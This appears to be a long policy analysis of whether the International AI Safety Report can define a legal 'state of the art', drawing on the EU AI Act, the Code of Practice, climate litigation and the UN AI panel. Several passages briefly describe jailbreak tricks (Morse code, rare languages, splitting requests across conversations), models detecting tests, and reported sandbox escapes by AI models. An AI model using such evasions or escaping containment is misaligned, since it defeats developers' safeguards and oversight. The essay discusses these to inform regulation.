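The UN now has a broader panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025. An open call drew more than 2,600 applications, from which the Secretary-General proposed 40 people, with no more than two of any nationality (United Nations, *FAQ*). The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China voted in favour.

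That gives the UN panel a wider political mandate than the report, which began at a summit of fewer than 30 countries. But governments don't approve the panel's text either. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to help guide the panel, and that richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
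|---|---|---|---|
| What governments do | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve summaries | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
| Who settles the text | Experts, with governments approving the summary | The chair | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| Pace | Six or seven years per cycle | About a year between full editions | Yearly, with shorter briefs in between |
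| Contributors' interests | Confidential disclosure, which a committee reviews | Published affiliations | Compulsory disclosure, but no published declarations in the first report |

The panel's main publication so far is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which its members wrote in three months. The report covers seven subjects, including the economy, human rights, child safety and the management of AI. It leaves out military uses, as the General Assembly required. The members also plan briefs on particular topics.

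The Preliminary Report covers much more ground than the 2026 edition and treats risk management as part of one subject in seven, so it is not yet a substitute for that edition as a technical reference. It says that evidence on how well governance instruments work "remains thin", and lists this among the possible topics for a later brief.

### Criticisms that apply to both

The UN panel drew criticism sooner than the International AI Safety Report did. A week after the panel's report came out, Tucker and colleagues argued that the panel had not shown how it secures its independence. Some of their objections also apply to the International AI Safety Report.

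The panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, but relies on developers' evidence for its claims about capabilities. The International AI Safety Report also relies on such evidence, although it at least marks industry-affiliated sources with asterisks.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel presents a consensus when its mandate is to document disagreement. The panel in effect replies with a disclaimer that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", which doesn't identify who disagrees about what. The AI report does somewhat better. For example, it says that experts disagree about the promise of methods for verifying a model's safety. But it doesn't set out each side's case in enough detail for a regulator to choose between them.

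Tucker and colleagues ask why the panel gives so much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and observe that this matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. Without questioning anyone's integrity, they argue that nobody can tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or its members' interests, because the panel doesn't explain how it ranked its topics.

Bengio and colleagues explain their report's focus on frontier AI by citing the declaration from Bletchley Park, which singled out frontier risks. They also say they narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation", but they don't say whom they consulted or what scope those people would have preferred.

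Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* accuses the panel of describing language models as independent operators when they are products that somebody made. One could make a similar complaint about the International AI Safety Report, which has a section on losing control of AI systems. The complaint applies less to the 2026 edition, because its risk management chapter is largely about what developers do and fail to do. Tucker and colleagues also credit the UN panel with insisting that AI's outcomes depend on human and institutional choices.

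### A rival or a complement?

The UN describes its panel as complementary to existing efforts, and Bengio describes his report in much the same way, though their claims to attention overlap a little. The United Nations (2026) announced the Preliminary Report as "the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI opportunities, risks and impacts", five months after the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the Preliminary Report cites. The word "opportunities" may justify the claim to be first, since the earlier report concentrates on risks.

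The larger difficulty is that the two projects share several people besides Bengio. Two of his Senior Advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are members of the UN panel, and so is Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the report's Expert Advisory Panel in July 2025. The UN's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel at that time was Amandeep Gill, who now coordinates the UN panel's secretariat.

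Some overlap is natural in a small field, and it should help the two groups avoid repeating each other's work. But a government that doubted Bengio's judgement would not get a fully independent second opinion from the UN.

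## Can a report that recommends nothing set a standard?

A developer accused of falling short of the state of the art could quote the International AI Safety Report in its defence. Bengio and colleagues call their account of risk management practices "descriptive" and write that best practices for safeguards "are not yet established". The developer could argue that they never meant to tell anyone what to do and doubted that best practices for safeguards had been settled.

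A developer's duty to meet the state of the art would come from a law, not from the report, which weakens the defence that the report recommends nothing. But the report would still have to establish what the state of the art is, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a description is enough to do that.

### The state of the art as a matter of fact

Many legal duties depend on documents that recommend nothing. A lease may let the rent rise each year with inflation, and landlord and tenant trust the published inflation rate partly because the statistics office takes no position on their rent. By the same argument, a law that requires developers to meet the state of the art already creates the duty and needs only a reliable outside account of what the state of the art is. A neutral survey is the natural source for that account. The ban on recommendations even helps, since companies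 and governments have less reason to fight over a description than over an instruction.

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* partly supports this view. It discusses high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applications or runs a power grid, which the Act regulates separately from general-purpose models. Teichmann defines the state of the art as the technology and knowledge reasonably available to practitioners at the time. He expects harmonised standards to specify it in most cases, but where none exists, he thinks providers might rely on a consensus in the scientific literature or on guidelines from authoritative bodies. Regulators and auditors may also consult reference documents to find out what the state of the art was when a system went into use. An old edition of the International AI Safety Report would suit this purpose well because it shows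 what experts knew at a particular date.

The argument works better for high-risk systems than for general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, the Act refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, and a survey by more than 100 experts is good evidence of what the field acknowledges. The Code of Practice sets a standard beyond best practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a consensus survey may be slow to include practices that meet it. But that higher standard also makes the remark about best practices less damaging than it first appears, because researchers can know which safeguard is the most advanced before companies have settled on using it.

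### The missing level

The comparison to inflation is flawed because "state of the art" comes with no formula. A lease fixes how much the rent goes up for each point of inflation, so nobody has to exercise judgement. With "state of the art", someone still has to decide how much protection is enough and what it may cost, and a developer can't use a survey that sets no level of adequacy to determine whether it has done enough.

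More research would not fill this gap. Teichmann points out that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and that balancing AI's benefits against them takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis. Bengio and colleagues note that acceptable risk thresholds may differ between regions because their institutions, cultures and politics differ. A report for more than 30 countries could hardly choose one threshold without favouring some of them over others.

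A third way to read the report is as evidence for setting a standard, not as a standard itself. The report establishes what exists and how well it works, and a regulator, court or legislature decides what to require and is accountable for that decision. This reading seems the most convincing because it accepts that much of the state of the art is a matter of fact, but not that the facts settle how much safety to demand. Its practical weakness is that the report has no effect until a body with the right powers takes it up.

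### How a description gains legal force

The most direct way for a report to set a standard is incorporation by reference, in which a law names an outside document and makes its contents binding. American states do this with the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. It works because the code consists of instructions that an electrician can follow and an inspector can check. The risk management chapter of the 2026 edition contains almost no such instructions, so a law that told developers to comply with it would require very little of them.

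Lawmakers who incorporate the report into law must also choose which edition to cite. If they cite a particular edition, the law goes out of date with it. Citing whichever edition is the latest lets Bengio's team change the law by revising the report, and nobody has given the team that power.

A regulator can use the report more selectively. It could issue guidance saying that it expects filters on certain kinds of chatbot, cite the report for the evidence that filters work, and add its own performance requirement and test. The guidance would then get its force from the regulator's authority, as good practice does in British workplaces. The AI Act has a more formal version of this. According to Teichmann, the European Commission can publish "common specifications" if the standards bodies are late, and these would describe state-of-the-art practice sooner than a standard could.

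A court can also consider the report as expert evidence, even if nobody has adopted it. In a negligence case, the court typically asks whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm and taken a precaution against it. Teichmann sees a similar idea in the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A developer would struggle to claim in 2026 that nobody could have foreseen criminals using its model for cyberattacks, when a public report backed by some 30 countries had described that misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies that reviewed the draft would find it hard to deny that they knew about it.

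Evidence that a precaution was available can count against a company even if its competitors did not take it either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. The judges decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

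However, foreseeability is only one part of a negligence claim. Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice, companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk, and responsibility is divided among those who develop a model, build applications on it, deploy it and use it. The report can show that a danger was foreseeable without showing which of these people should have acted to prevent it.

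### Climate assessments in court

Courts have already had to decide the legal consequences of non-binding scientific assessments. The clearest case is the environmental foundation Urgenda's suit against the Dutch state. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld an order requiring the state to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020.

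The figure came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its 2007 assessment included a scenario in which developed countries as a group cut their emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020, giving the world a good chance of limiting warming to 2°C. The judges agreed with the government that this target was not binding in itself. They reached a binding minimum in several steps:

1. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges a state to take suitable measures against a real and immediate risk to people's lives. The Netherlands therefore had to do its part against climate change.
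2. Governments had repeatedly endorsed the need for cuts on this scale at climate conferences between 2007 and 2015, and EU bodies had spoken of 30 per cent. The judges treated this broad agreement as a guide to what the convention required.
3. The Dutch government had itself aimed for 30 per cent until 2011, and had considered a cut of 25 to 40 per cent necessary to stay on a credible path to the 2°C goal.
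4. It later lowered its target to 20 per cent as part of an EU commitment, but could not explain why the smaller cut was still responsible. The judges therefore held it to the bottom of the range.

The assessment supplied the number, but the number became a duty only through the governments' agreement and the state's own record. Even then, the judges wrote that courts must show restraint with non-binding texts and may rule this way only in clear-cut cases. They left the choice of measures to the government.

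The Dutch government also argued that the panel's next assessment had superseded the 2007 scenario. The judges disagreed, because the later assessment focused on 2030 and beyond and contained no targets for 2020. Its new scenarios also relied largely on removing greenhouse gases from the atmosphere with technology that nobody could yet use on a sufficient scale. A finding can therefore keep its weight when a newer edition leaves the subject out. This could matter for the AI report, because the 2026 edition leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covers.

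The AI report could support only part of this reasoning. It has no figure comparable to 25 per cent, and governments have not endorsed its findings individually. The closest parallel to the abandoned Dutch target is a safeguard that a developer promised in its own safety framework and later dropped. A regulator could use the report to show that the safeguard still works and ask the developer to justify the change. The parallel is loose, though, because the Dutch case concerned a state's duty to protect its residents, and a company's duties would have to come from other laws.

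In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the first time that a state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights by doing too little about climate change. KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, had brought the case with four individual women. The court's *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases* summarises the holding as a right to effective protection by the state from the serious effects of climate change on life and health. KlimaSeniorinnen (2024) stresses that the judgment rests on over 100 pages of facts and law that Switzerland and the other member states had recognised.

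The women's arguments in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024) show that turning an assessment into a claim against a particular defendant can take a lot of work. They cited the climate panel's findings and Switzerland's treaty commitments as proof that the state knew of the danger. But they also needed a figure for Switzerland, and the panel gives only a global budget for future emissions, so they commissioned an expert report that divided up the budget using a method from a policy paper the government itself relied on. It concluded that Switzerland's share would run out between 2030 and 2033. Similarly, someone suing an AI developer could use the International AI Safety Report to show that filters generally work, but would need another expert to show what this developer's filter should have achieved.

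The court requires states to keep their emission targets up to date on the basis of the "best available evidence" (Strasbourg Observers, 2024). Judge Eicke, who dissented in part, feared that courts were ill-equipped to check whether states had done so. His worry applies at least as much to AI, where the evidence is thinner and changes faster. It is a good reason to leave standard-setting to a specialised regulator where one exists.

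The International Court of Justice went furthest in identifying a source. In an unusual step, its judges met the climate panel's chair and eight other scientists in private in November 2024 to understand the panel's main findings, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*. In July 2025 the court unanimously adopted an advisory opinion that underscores the panel's role in providing the best available science, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, treats "best available science" as a legal standard in the opinion. The opinion is not binding either, but the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *The international court of justice confirms the obligations and consequences*, expects it to carry substantial legal, political and moral weight.

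No court seems to have recognised the AI report in this way. The climate panel also had decades to earn its standing, and governments approve its summaries.

### From reference document to permit

EU environmental law turns descriptions into legal requirements more routinely. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive, large plants such as refineries and cement works need a permit based on the "best available techniques". A technique counts as available if it has been developed to a scale at which the industry can use it in economically and technically viable conditions.

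The Commission organises an exchange of information among governments, companies and environmental groups to produce a reference document for each industry. Much of each document is descriptive, like the AI report's table of safeguards, and covers the techniques that plants use, the emissions they achieve and emerging techniques. But it also contains conclusions about which techniques are best, usually with a range of emission levels that plants can reach by using them.

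The Commission adopts these conclusions as a legal decision after a committee of member states votes on the draft. From then on, permitting authorities must set limits that keep a plant's emissions within the range, and they have four years to bring existing permits into line. They can allow higher emissions if the plant's location, local environmental conditions or technical characteristics would make the cost of compliance disproportionate to the environmental benefit.

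The emission levels are binding, but the techniques are not. The conclusions describe the techniques they list as "neither prescriptive nor exhaustive", so a plant can use others that protect the environment at least as well. The Code of Practice similarly lets AI developers use equally safe alternatives.

Under the directive's predecessor, authorities only had to take the reference documents into account, and permits often fell short of what the documents described. The EU responded by giving the conclusions legal force, and it did not need to rewrite the descriptive parts as instructions. This suggests that the AI report's descriptive style is not a major obstacle to using it the same way.

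The lack of data is a bigger obstacle. The reference documents draw on measurements from working plants, in units that regulators have agreed on, such as milligrams of dust per cubic metre of waste gas. AI developers rarely publish comparable figures for their safeguards. A body writing conclusions about AI safeguards would first have to agree on how to measure them and get the measurements from developers.

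### A chatbot without filters

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose chatbot without filters on what users type or what the model answers. The company relies only on having trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A user then gets the chatbot to help with a serious crime, and a regulator investigates.

The 2026 edition would help the regulator with the general facts about filters. Bengio and colleagues describe monitoring and control tools of this kind as widely used. The Emirati company G42, for example, plans to filter prompts starting at the second of its four risk levels. Filters help, but they use some extra computing power and don't stop every attack.

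The edition also shows why it is risky to rely on refusals. Researchers have got models to answer harmful requests written in Morse code, or in languages such as Swahili that are rare in the training data. They have also split a request into harmless-looking parts, for example by asking in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires to connect to start the engine. Many leading models now resist most of these tricks, but people keep finding new ones.

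Given these facts, the company could not plausibly claim that filters were still experimental, or that it had no reason to expect its training to fail. Teichmann suggests that if a provider does the bare minimum while its peers typically do more, a regulator might judge its measures inappropriate. The report would be useful evidence of what those peers do.

The report's general assessment of filters would not prove that a particular company had to use them, because it does not show how much a filter would have added to the company's other protections. The model might be too weak to give dangerous help, the company might have removed the dangerous material from the training data, or only vetted hospital staff might have access.

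The benefit also has to be worth the burden, which depends on figures the report does not give. A filter might stop 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly block one harmless request in 200. If the chatbot receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful, the filter stops 95 harmful requests and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. Most people would accept that if the harmful requests were about making a pathogen, but they might not if the requests were for help with cheating in an exam. These numbers are invented. A regulator would need real ones for the company's own model, and would then have to decide whether stopping the harmful requests justified blocking the harmless ones.

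A victim suing for negligence would usually also have to show that a filter would have prevented the harm. If the criminal had split the request between two conversations, a filter that checked each conversation separately would probably have let both parts through. The company might then escape liability for that harm, even if a careful developer would have installed a filter.

Installing filters would not have been enough to clear the company either. Bengio and colleagues write that the existence of effective safeguards does not by itself ensure safety, because developers adopt and implement them differently. A company could install a filter that catches only a short list of banned words and truthfully report that it has a filter. The AI report gives developers no presumption of conformity like the one machinery manufacturers get from harmonised standards. To tell a good filter from a token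 one, the regulator would have to choose a test, then set the share of harmful requests a filter must stop and the share of harmless ones it may block.

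## How does the EU Code of Practice use the report?

The Code's final Safety and Security chapter does not name the International AI Safety Report, under its current title or an earlier one. The report can still matter to companies that sign the Code, because the Code requires state-of-the-art methods in several places and also requires companies to gather research on their models' risks. Companies largely choose what to read, unless the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, directs them to a particular publication.

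### What the drafts refer to

Thirteen independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, wrote three public drafts of the Code and then the final version. Only the interim version of the report existed when the first two drafts came out in November and December 2024. The 2025 edition appeared about six weeks before the third draft and more than five months before the final text of July 2025, so the drafters had time to cite it.

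The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) ends with a list of the material it draws on, including the G7's code of conduct, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers made in Seoul, and the declaration from the Bletchley summit. The interim report is not on the list, although it came out of the same summit. The list also mentions outputs from "relevant government" bodies, which might cover the interim report because the British government commissioned it, but the phrase is too vague to give any one document special standing.

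The chairs credit the "evolving literature on AI governance" in their opening statements to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but they do not name any of it. The third draft's list of commitments does not name the International AI Safety Report either.

The drafting plans came closer to giving the report a role in the Code. The chairs wanted a "future-proof" Code and suggested that it could refer to "dynamic sources of information that providers can be expected to monitor". Their examples were incident databases, consensus standards, risk registers, risk management frameworks and guidance from the AI Office. An annual scientific review would suit this purpose well, but none of the three drafts includes one among its examples.

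The final chapter uses terms like "best practice" and "state of the art" instead of such a list. The Future Society calls these terms dynamic references because their content can change without a formal revision of the Code.

### Two ways to cite a study

Samwald and colleagues name only one outside study in the final chapter, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND. The study's role changed between drafts, which shows how much the legal effect of a citation depends on its wording.

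The third draft would have required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The draft linked SL3, one of RAND's security levels, to stopping well-resourced attackers who lack the means of a state. An outside study would therefore have set how much protection a company had to provide.

In the final chapter, the Code itself describes the attackers. A company's security goal must cover outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. RAND's study is now only an example of relevant guidance. A company must tell the AI Office how far its security measures align with such guidance, but it can depart from RAND's advice.

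The third draft could not have used the AI report as it used the RAND study, because the report has no equivalent of SL3 for a content filter or a red team. The Code could easily have included the weaker kind of citation, for example by requiring signatories to explain where their safeguards depart from the evidence in the latest edition. As the Code stands, a company does not breach it merely by ignoring the report.

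The AI Office can still cite the report as evidence, because the Code's definition of the state of the art does not restrict which research counts. Even if the detailed measures in an earlier draft cited the report, that would not change this, because companies sign only the final text.

### How the AI Office could bring the report in

When signatories identify a model's risks, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, from the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises it, and from other initiatives "endorsed for this purpose by the AI Office". Samwald and colleagues give the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example of such an initiative. If the AI Office endorsed the International AI Safety Report for this purpose, signatories would have to consider its findings about risks. They would not have to consider its findings about safeguards, because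 this provision covers only risk identification.

Signatories must also collect information that is not specific to one model, using methods such as literature reviews, expert panels and forecasts, and use it when designing evaluations and modelling how harm could occur. The AI report is an obvious place to start. The Code does not require a literature review in every case, but a company whose research missed a danger described in the report would have trouble defending that research as thorough.

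Guidance would have a wider effect. Signatories accept that they must interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. The AI Office could therefore influence what counts as a state-of-the-art evaluation by issuing guidance on red-teaming that cites the report on the method's known weaknesses. It would not have to reopen the Code, which could be slow because companies would need to sign any update, as the chairs noted in the European Commission's third draft.

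### Where the Code requires the state of the art

The European Commission's web page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the safety chapter as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices". Some parts do this, such as the security appendix, which lists encryption of at least 256 bits and checks, at least every six months, on who has access to a model's weights. Elsewhere the chapter requires the state of the art without describing it, so readers have to look for it in other sources.

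Most of these requirements concern how companies assess risk:

| What must be state of the art | What the 2026 edition offers | What a company would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The company's Safety and Security Framework (Commitment 1) | A comparison of twelve companies' frameworks | A judgement of which approach is best |
| Model evaluations (Measure 3.2) | Descriptions of benchmarks and red-teaming, with their weaknesses | A test protocol for each risk |
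| Risk modelling (Measure 3.3) | Short explanations of threat modelling and related methods | A reason to prefer one method to another |
| Risk estimation (Measure 3.4) | Entries on risk matrices and probabilistic risk assessment | Data for the estimate |
| Elicitation, or getting a model to show its full abilities (Appendix 3.2) | A warning that models increasingly detect tests | A standard for how hard to try |
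| Tests of whether safeguards work (Appendix 3.3) | Attack success rates and references to studies | An agreed measure and a pass mark |

The wording on evaluations became stricter between drafts. The first draft required "best-in-class" evaluations, which suggests a comparison with what other companies do. The final text requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and the Code places the state of the art beyond what providers already accept.

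The Code's appendix on evaluations is in some ways more specific than anything in the report, and a company would learn more from it about how to organise an evaluation. Evaluators should normally get at least 20 business days, and they should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also try at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the relevant criminals or other attackers could.

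The report is more useful for identifying tests that no longer work. Under Appendix 2, for example, a company can avoid some duties, including evaluation by outside experts, if its new model is similarly safe to an older one or safer. It must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from minor differences. If many models already score near the top of a benchmark, a much more capable model could match its predecessor's score and appear equally safe. The AI Office could cite the 2026 edition's warning about such benchmarks to reject the comparison.

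The two documents also use different terms. Samwald and colleagues use "risk modelling" for one of the two things that the 2026 edition calls "threat modelling", so an engineer going from the Code to the report has to look up "threat modelling" and pick the right definition.

### Safeguards only have to be "appropriate"

The Code does not expressly require state-of-the-art safeguards. Commitment II.6 of the third draft required safety mitigations to be "proportionate and state-of-the-art", but Commitment 5 of the final chapter requires them to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against attempts to get round them or train them away.

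The change gives companies more freedom in choosing measures, because ordinary best practice can sometimes be appropriate. For example, a company could argue that an older filter is good enough for its particular model. Under the third draft, the AI Office could have answered that better filters existed. Now it would also have to explain why the older one was not appropriate.

The difference may be smaller in practice, because companies must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to test whether their safeguards work. The more a company relies on a safeguard to keep a risk acceptable, the more thorough the test has to be. A company is therefore allowed to install an ordinary filter but has to attack it with the best available methods, and a weak filter would probably fail. The framework in which the company describes its planned safeguards must also be state of the art, and the company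 would struggle to defend it as such if those safeguards were obsolete.

The AI report's most developed technical material, its table of 17 safeguards, is therefore relevant to the commitment where the state of the art is a default rather than an express requirement. The table is still useful there. Samwald and colleagues list both data filtering and quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour among their eight examples of safety mitigations, without indicating that the guarantees are less mature. The AI report's 2026 edition makes this difference in maturity clear.

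### Voluntary, adequate and not conclusive

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Commission, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means.

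The Commission lists 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the 28 are small firms that probably have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

Companies that don't sign the Code still have to consider the state of the art, because the AI Act's own requirement for evaluations applies to them too. They have more freedom in how they meet that requirement, but they have to persuade the AI Office that they comply without the help of a method it has already accepted.

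Samwald and colleagues write that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office could find that a signatory had followed the Code and still broken the law, though it would presumably need a strong reason after endorsing the Code as adequate. The AI report has even less bearing on compliance. It can help to interpret a phrase in the Code, which is itself voluntary.

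The Code gives the AI Office a way to make companies discuss the evidence. When signatories rely on a best practice, a state-of-the-art method or a more innovative one to meet the Code, they must record why they chose it and produce that record on request. An official could then compare their reasoning with the report and the studies it cites, and ask about any conflict.

### The same people on both projects

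While chairing the report, Bengio also chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, which was responsible for safeguards. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of that group, and Marietje Schaake, who chaired the working group on governance, also had roles in both projects. The EU's nominee to the report's Expert Advisory Panel in July 2025 worked at the AI Office. So even without a citation to show it, the people who wrote the Code and the officials who apply it knew the report well.

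Having some of the same people work on the report and the Code has advantages. Someone who has just reviewed the research on safeguards is less likely to demand one that does not exist, or to overlook one that works. Few people know this field well enough to write either document, so a rule against working on both would have excluded some of the Code's best-qualified drafters. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The 2026 edition of the report covers the same risks, so a company can use its chapters on capabilities and risks with little adaptation.

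The drafting process put checks on Bengio's influence over the Code. He was one of nine chairs and vice-chairs named on the safety chapter. The AI Office chose the drafters partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests. Companies, researchers and civil society groups sent 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 on the second, and the drafters made substantial changes.

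The overlap becomes a problem when someone uses one document to confirm the other. Suppose a company disputes that the Code requires a certain kind of test, and the AI Office replies that the International AI Safety Report supports the test. The company could answer that the same scientist led the drafting of the Code's technical measures and had final say over the report. The test might still be good, but the agreement between the Code and the report would be little evidence for it.

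The two documents could reinforce each other in a misleading way even if they had entirely different authors. The International AI Safety Report describes current practices, including the Code. If companies adopt outside evaluations because they signed the Code, a later edition of the report may record that such evaluations have become common. A regulator could then cite that edition as evidence that they are part of the state of the art. But their adoption would show only that companies had followed the Code, not that the evaluations reduce risk. If the drafters left a measure out of the Code, fewer companies may try it, so researchers may learn less about it and later surveys may have less evidence to include.

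The overlap in authorship seems to have helped the drafting, but it would do harm in a dispute. The AI Office can limit the harm by citing the original studies instead of the report's summary of them, and by treating evidence that companies use a measure separately from evidence that it works. In contested cases, it could also consult members of the Scientific Panel who had no part in either document. The overlap may also explain why the Code does not mention the report, since it would have been awkward for Bengio to make his own publication a reference for companies. But the drafters have not given that as a reason, and they named very few outside documents of any kind.

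### A process and a public register

Eder and colleagues also propose a way to organise the expert validation of new measures. The Future Society sets out three steps:

1. Monitoring finds gaps where existing measures are inadequate or missing, for example because a new risk has emerged.
2. Companies, academics, civil society and independent experts develop measures to fill the gaps. They share the results with the AI Office and, where appropriate, more widely.
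3. The AI Office assesses whether a measure qualifies as the new state of the art, with help from the Scientific Panel where necessary, and announces the result.

The AI Office would maintain a register of current state-of-the-art measures and record the outcome there. Anyone could see the overview, but access to sensitive details would be tiered so that attackers could not use the register to learn how to defeat a safeguard. In the near term, a taskforce of signatories can already inform companies about the state of the art, but the register would also inform researchers, smaller developers and the public.

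The Future Society recommends that the AI Office explain how it will judge a measure's effectiveness and open secure channels for submitting evidence. It also recommends that the Office draw regularly on safety institutes and other expert networks, and give the Scientific Panel a formal role in issuing opinions on disputed or especially important claims.

The Future Society's summary does not give the AI report a role in this process, but the report would fit the first step best. Each section of the 2026 edition identifies gaps in the evidence, and the section on technical safeguards records where known attacks still succeed. The AI Office could use these passages as a free, widely reviewed list of problems to investigate. It would have to add any developments since publication.

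In the second step, the report would mainly be a guide to the literature. The AI Office needs experimental results that it can check, and these are in the studies rather than in the report's summaries of them. For data filtering, the useful submission would be the *Deep Ignorance* paper.

The third step requires a decision that Bengio and colleagues cannot make, because their mandate rules out recommendations. A register entry on data filtering would have to specify which models the measure suits, what result a company should achieve, and how the AI Office weighed the burden. The entry could cite the report as evidence, alongside evidence from companies.

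Much of that company evidence should already be reaching the AI Office. Before placing a model on the market, signatories must report how they tested it, which safeguards they use and where these fall short. They normally have to update these reports at least every six months for their most capable models. The reports could help fill the gap in public evidence about safeguards in actual products. The AI Office has to protect companies' confidential information, so it could probably not publish most of the figures. But it could use them to decide what belongs in the register, and publish its conclusion with a general explanation.

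Companies might treat a register as a complete list and stop looking for better measures. The AI Office could reduce this risk by stating that a measure can be state of the art before it is listed, but companies would then lose some of the certainty that makes a register attractive. Assessing measures also takes skilled staff. If the AI Office fell behind, the register would go out of date as the report does, with more serious consequences because companies would be following it.

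### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the rules started to apply. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Scientific Panel can alert the AI Office to risks it thinks need attention.

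In May 2026, less than three months before these powers began, The Future Society was still recommending guidance on how to assess the state of the art. The European Commission's page on the Code refers companies to guidelines on key concepts in the rules for general-purpose AI, but mentions none on this question. Public announcements may not cover everything the AI Office has done, because requests for documents and discussions with companies about their safeguards can stay confidential.

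This summer's incidents at OpenAI, a signatory, show what the AI Office could examine. The Code requires a company to send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes cyberattacks. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The attack on Hugging Face seems to qualify, though OpenAI might dispute whether the duty covers an attack during an internal test. Both the AI Office and OpenAI could check whether a report arrived on time without knowing the state of the art.

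It is harder to say what OpenAI had to change after the incident. A serious incident that casts doubt on a company's safety framework is a reason to reassess it, and the company must then ensure that the framework is at least state of the art. Samwald and colleagues count AI models among possible "insider threats" and list sandboxes as protection against a model that tries to copy itself out of a company's systems. To judge whether OpenAI's sandboxes were good enough, the AI Office would have to find out what better containment was available at the time.

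The 2026 edition would not help much with sandbox escapes, because its entry on sandboxing does not discuss them. The investigations by OpenAI and METR are more informative. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all confirmed containment failures, and all three signed the Code. If they have reported their serious incidents as the Code requires, the AI Office has evidence about failed sandboxes that may never be available for the next edition.

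## How have other governments used the report?

The EU's Code of Practice does not mention the International AI Safety Report, but researchers and legislators in California cited it while the state was preparing its frontier AI law. They cited it on the capabilities and possible dangers of AI systems, and on the difficulty of making policy with little evidence. None of these uses makes it a reference for the state of the art. A government would use it that way if it relied on the report's assessment of a technique, for instance by requiring content filters because Bengio and colleagues found them effective.

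Governments seem to have rarely used the report as a statement of the state of the art in AI risk management. Of four documents that draw on it (two from California, one from Australia and one from Singapore), only the Australian one clearly repeats one of its judgments about safeguards, and that document sets no rules. This is a small sample, and British parliamentary papers, summit declarations, company safety frameworks, regulators' decisions and court filings may contain other examples.

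### California and the evidence dilemma

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safeguards and outside audits for the most powerful models. He then had three scholars lead a working group on how the state should govern frontier AI. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in it that they "build directly upon" the 2025 edition of the international report for their account of the technology.

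They took their lists of what models could and could not do from the report's 2025 edition. Models could, for example, help programmers with small and medium-sized tasks, but could not carry out a research project over several days. They also adopted the report's three categories of risk and its distinction between risks that had already caused documented harm (scams, bias and privacy violations) and those for which the evidence was growing but unclear (biological attacks, large-scale job losses and loss of control).

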